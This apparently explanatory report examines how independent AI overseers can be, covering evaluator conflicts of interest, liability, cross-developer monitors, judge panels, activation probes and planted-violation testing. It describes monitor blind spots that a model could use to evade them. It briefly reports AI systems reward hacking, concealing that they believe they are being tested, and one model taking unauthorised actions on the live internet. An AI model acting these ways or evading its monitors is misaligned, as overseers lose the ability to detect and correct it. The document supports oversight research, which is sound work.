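Critics think evaluators become dependent when they are close to the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, which he also considers too small for the job. His strongest objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority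 it has given METR. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external reviewers and their access, but it is voluntary, and the company had revised it four times by February.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had similar ties to the groups checking them. His concern is partly about appearances, which matter because public trust is one of the main reasons to have an outside evaluator. The IESBA code also covers appearances, through a test of whether a reasonable and informed outsider would think an auditor's integrity or objectivity was compromised.

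None of this proves that METR's findings are biased, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and METR admitted that a similar concern affected how it drafted its report on OpenAI.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that supervisors station inside large banks. Those examiners are just as close to the company they check and can also become friendly with its staff. But the law gives them access, and the bank can't remove them after a critical report.

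### Who is liable when an AI overseer fails?

In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't responsible for misleading advice from its chatbot. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. A company that blamed its monitor for missing a theft by its AI agent would probably also be held responsible.

It may still be hard to prove that the company was careless. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which people review a model's flags. In that arrangement, the fault could lie with the model, the reviewers, or whoever decided how many transcripts to review.

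The US judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test for carelessness in 1947. A company should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a better monitor costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. It prevents $2 million of losses a year on average, so a company that doesn't buy it looks careless. But nobody can do this calculation without knowing how much better the new monitor is at catching violations. A company that measures its monitor's miss rate may produce evidence that a victim can use against it, and without that measurement the victim has little evidence. Unless courts treat the failure to test as careless in itself, liability could discourage companies from testing their monitors.

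If one vendor sold both the agent and the monitor, the customer's claim will depend largely on a contract that the vendor probably wrote. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, let victims claim for a defective product without proving carelessness. But the rules compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damage to personal property, so a business that lost money because a monitor missed a leak would generally have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

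Outside auditors may face less liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's accounts weren't liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on them. The judges worried that accountants would otherwise owe money to an unlimited number of strangers. Some US states have since allowed more such claims. But under the New York approach, members of the public who relied on a careless AI audit would struggle to sue the auditor. The developer, as the auditor's client, could sue more easily, but would have a weak case if its own model had caused the mistake.

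## Which arrangements make an AI overseer more independent?

The most direct way to make an overseer more independent is to use another developer's model. This removes shared weights, family and developer as sources of dependence, but not shared training data. It helps more against inherited traits than against the ordinary mistakes that leading models from different companies share.

The main problem is confidentiality. An AI agent's transcripts can contain source code, security details and unreleased research, which a company won't want to send to a competitor. The company could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then control the monitor's instructions and threshold, so the monitor would again depend on the company in one of the ways it wanted to avoid. An outside evaluator could control those settings while the transcripts stay inside the company.

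Evaluators can sometimes check a claim without seeing the confidential information behind it. Redwood Research proposes that outside evaluators verify how much computation companies' models can do without writing anything out. It suggests that interviewing employees could be enough, even without access to the models' designs, if employees also had a way to blow the whistle to the evaluator. Evaluators might use the same method to check whether a monitor and an agent share a base model.

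An outside model that a company can run privately may also be weaker than the company's own, but extra computing can make up some of the difference. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor got better at overseeing a strong agent when it had more computing to reason with, and that the extra computing helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought.

### Do panels help?

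A company can also have several models vote, so that no single model's connections decide the outcome. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues reported that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed one large judge across six datasets. The panel showed less bias towards its members' own output and cost less than a seventh as much.

Later tests were less encouraging. In Kohli's study, which found nine judges equivalent to about two independent ones, the best single judge beat the whole panel by 6.5 percentage points on a second dataset and 2.5 on a third. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy the panel lost to shared errors. On the first dataset, even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

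These results are more compatible with Verga's than they seem. Verga's team compared its panel with one large model, whereas Kohli compared his with whichever member turned out best. The best member was a Qwen model on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, so a company that can't tell in advance which judge will do best still has some reason to use a panel.

A panel's independence also depends on which judges are on it. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on whether an answer was right. They then took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate because the strong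 judges had been duplicating each other's work. Finding these swaps required knowing the correct answers, so a company would need labelled cases of its own.

Kohli's and Li's panels decided by majority vote, but a monitor could use a stricter rule. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines one in which AI-written database code passes only if every judge accepts it. Adding a judge under that rule can't raise the miss rate, because one objection stops the code, but it can raise the number of false alarms. If three monitors each flag 5 per cent of innocent transcripts and their false alarms are unrelated, together they flag about 14 per cent.

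### Hiding the author and limiting what it can say

Removing the author's name from a transcript is easy but probably achieves little, since author labels barely changed Claude's scores in Anthropic's test. Moving the transcript to a new conversation reduces self-attribution bias more, but a judge may still favour a familiar style. A company could have an unrelated model rewrite the text to disguise that style, but the rewrite might leave out the detail that reveals a violation.

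Limiting what the overseen model may say to the overseer helps prevent capture, and human reviewers need this protection too. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to analyse a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One problem they identified, described in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, is that an agent submits its code with its own explanation attached, and even a sharp reviewer tends to accept the agent's account of what it meant to do. Krishnan's experiment suggests that AI auditors have the same weakness.

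Withholding an agent's reasoning from the monitor may hide the only evidence that the agent did poor work on purpose. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that asking a model follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the model's answers, made the model easier to monitor. A company could try to use this reasoning without letting it sway the monitor unnoticed, by having the monitor record one verdict on the agent's actions before it reads any explanation and another afterward. The company would have to run the monitor twice, but if the second verdict is milder, someone can check whether the explanation contained new evidence or only a better argument.

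### Does it help to put one agent in charge of safety?

Having agents criticize each other might replace an independent overseer without adding another agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and several alternatives in *Aligning AI Teams*. They built on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that a team of models could behave worse than one of its members working alone.

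In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching enough of the cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget. In a second task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to attract views without spreading misinformation, and again couldn't fully achieve both goals.

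The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model. On the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 for Opus 4.1. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task poorly predicted its result on the other.

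Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap with three kinds of review, each with ordinary or safety-focused instructions. Coders reviewed each other's work, had their own reviewers, or submitted their work to the manager. None of the six combinations worked reliably, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The researchers had more success when the manager named one coder as safety lead, with power to change any file, and wrote a safety document for the whole team before dividing up the work. The table gives the improvement over the ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points.

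| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Only the combination was reliable across models and tasks. In another test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command scored higher on ethics than a single consultant, and adding a safety document raised their scores further.

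The sepsis result probably occurred because each coder checked its own part and nobody checked the whole program. For sepsis, three behaviours (testing the complete program, noticing harm, and trying to fix it) statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between single agents and teams. For the recommender, they accounted for only 16 per cent, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified these behaviours in the transcripts, so the explanation also depends on one Claude model's interpretation of how other Claude models behaved.

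The safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents, so the improvement came from giving one agent the job of overseeing safety and the power to do it, not from using a less related overseer. But a lead that also helps build the system is reviewing its own team's work, so its approval gives outsiders only weak evidence that the system is safer, even if it is.

### Can an overseer read a model's internal activity?

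An overseer that reads a model's internal activity relies less on what the model writes. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, for example by giving it activations from runs with and without cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect the hacking as it happens. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

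Other tools put activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of models trained at Anthropic to do this. One model describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both are rewarded for how accurately the activation is rebuilt, so the description has to carry information about it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

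However, the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. Both models in each pair also start as copies of the model under study, so the tool replaces that model's description of itself with one produced by two models derived from it.

Developers want these tools partly because models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

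Outsiders who want to read a model's activations need access to its weights or must ask the developer to run the tool for them. Monitoring activations can therefore make an overseer less reliant on the agent's own account of its behavior but more reliant on the company that built the agent.

### Measuring and publishing what the overseer misses

Planting known violations shows how much an overseer's ties matter in practice, though it doesn't remove any of them. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, so such tests are needed. Planting more cases gives a more precise estimate of a monitor's miss rate. If a monitor misses 5 of 50, its true miss rate could plausibly be between 3 and 22 per cent. If it misses 50 of 500, the range narrows to between 7.5 and 13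 per cent.

One round of planted violations won't remain a valid test of the monitor for long. Help Net Security describes how companies may make changes that can seem sensible at the time, such as deleting monitoring rules that never flagged anything or installing a new model while the monitor still evaluates it against the old model's behavior. Carlucci and colleagues inferred these problems from public documents without observing a company, but they are plausible enough to justify planting new violations after every major change. Someone outside the monitoring team should choose the violations, because engineers who know them will be tempted to tune the monitor to catch exactly those.

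Random human re-checks stop an overseer from deciding everything that people see. They work badly on unflagged transcripts when violations are rare. If a monitor misses two violations among a million transcripts, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one. Re-checks work much better on flags that a filter has discarded. Suppose the filter discards 950 flags a week, two of which are real violations. Reading 100 of them at random gives a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and doing this for ten weeks raises the chance to 89 per cent. At half an hour per flag, the reading takes 50 hours a week.

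In Gujarat, re-checks also made auditors more honest, because the auditors had money to lose. Re-checks wouldn't have this effect on a model, but they could discourage the people who run it from loosening a filter to save time.

A developer that publishes its monitor's misses has less control over what outsiders learn. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary disclosure process, with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Reports like these help readers judge a monitor if they state whether the monitor, an employee or an outsider found each problem. But six cases reveal little about how often a monitor misses problems, particularly when the company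 chooses them.

Outsiders who run their own tests can find and disclose problems without relying on the developer. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, which Anthropic acknowledged.

Publishing a detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses could help a future model evade it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. A company could publish how many planted violations its monitor missed without describing them.

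### A design with two monitors

Suppose a company has a strong in-house monitor that misses 10 per cent of violations. The company can afford to run a second monitor on the 50,000 transcripts a week in which agents had the most power to cause damage. These transcripts contain 60 violations, of which the first monitor misses six. The second monitor could be another copy of the first or a weaker one from an outside developer. The invented figures below show what the choice depends on.

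| | Second copy of the strong monitor | Weaker outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Violations it misses on its own | 10% | 35% |
| Share of the first monitor's misses that it catches | 20% | 40% |
| Violations that both monitors miss | 8% | 6% |
| Correlation with the first monitor's misses | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Extra violations found per week | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Extra false alarms per week | 10 | 50 |
| Extra reading per week | About 6 hours | About 26 hours |

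The outside monitor is much worse on its own than the second copy, but it finds twice as many of the violations that the first monitor missed. By the joint-miss formula, it remains the better addition if the correlation is below about 0.31. At a correlation of 0.17, the outside monitor could miss up to 54 per cent of violations and still match the second copy. Hossain's team found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading and weaker models, but on a different kind of task.

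The second copy produces about eight new false alarms for each extra violation it finds, against 21 for the outside monitor, because it shares most of its false alarms with the first copy. A company with only six hours of reading time a week might choose the second copy, but one with 26 hours should choose the outside monitor, if the assumptions hold. The company would need to plant about 800 violations to find out whether the outside monitor catches 40 per cent of the first copy's misses and the second copy only 20 per cent.

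The company also shouldn't use its strong monitor to filter the outside monitor's flags. The strong monitor has already classified those transcripts as harmless and would probably do so again. People need to read the flags for the outside monitor's independence to be useful.

### Where can the chain of overseers end?

People can't reread a million transcripts, but they can check an AI overseer in ways that take far less time. For a company of this size, a week's checks might look like this:

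| Check | What people do | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare the number of agent sessions in the server logs with the number the monitor received | 1 |
| Settings | Read the record of changes to instructions, thresholds and filters | 2 |
| Misses | Plant 20 violations and count how many reach a person | 20 |
| Discarded flags | Read 100 at random | 50 |

This adds up to 73 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. The coverage check would have been useful at OpenAI, where monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Planted violations take time to write but almost none to mark, because whoever wrote them knows the answers. After 25 weeks the company would have 500 results, enough for a fairly precise miss rate.

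People can do these checks without another AI overseer, so the chain of overseers can end with them for some questions, though not all. A person who spends half an hour reviewing a ten-hour run will still miss things, and nobody can plant a kind of violation they haven't thought of. For the public's benefit, at least one of the two people should work for an outside evaluator and choose the planted cases without telling the company.

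Evaluators also need someone to report to who can act on bad results. When Carlucci and colleagues combined the published safety frameworks with other public documents, they found no named person or role with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They did find a named role that could allow temporary use before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw that permission. Someone inside each company may well have these powers. Publishing who holds them would take very little effort, and an evaluator who found that a monitor was missing half its planted violations would then know whom to contact.
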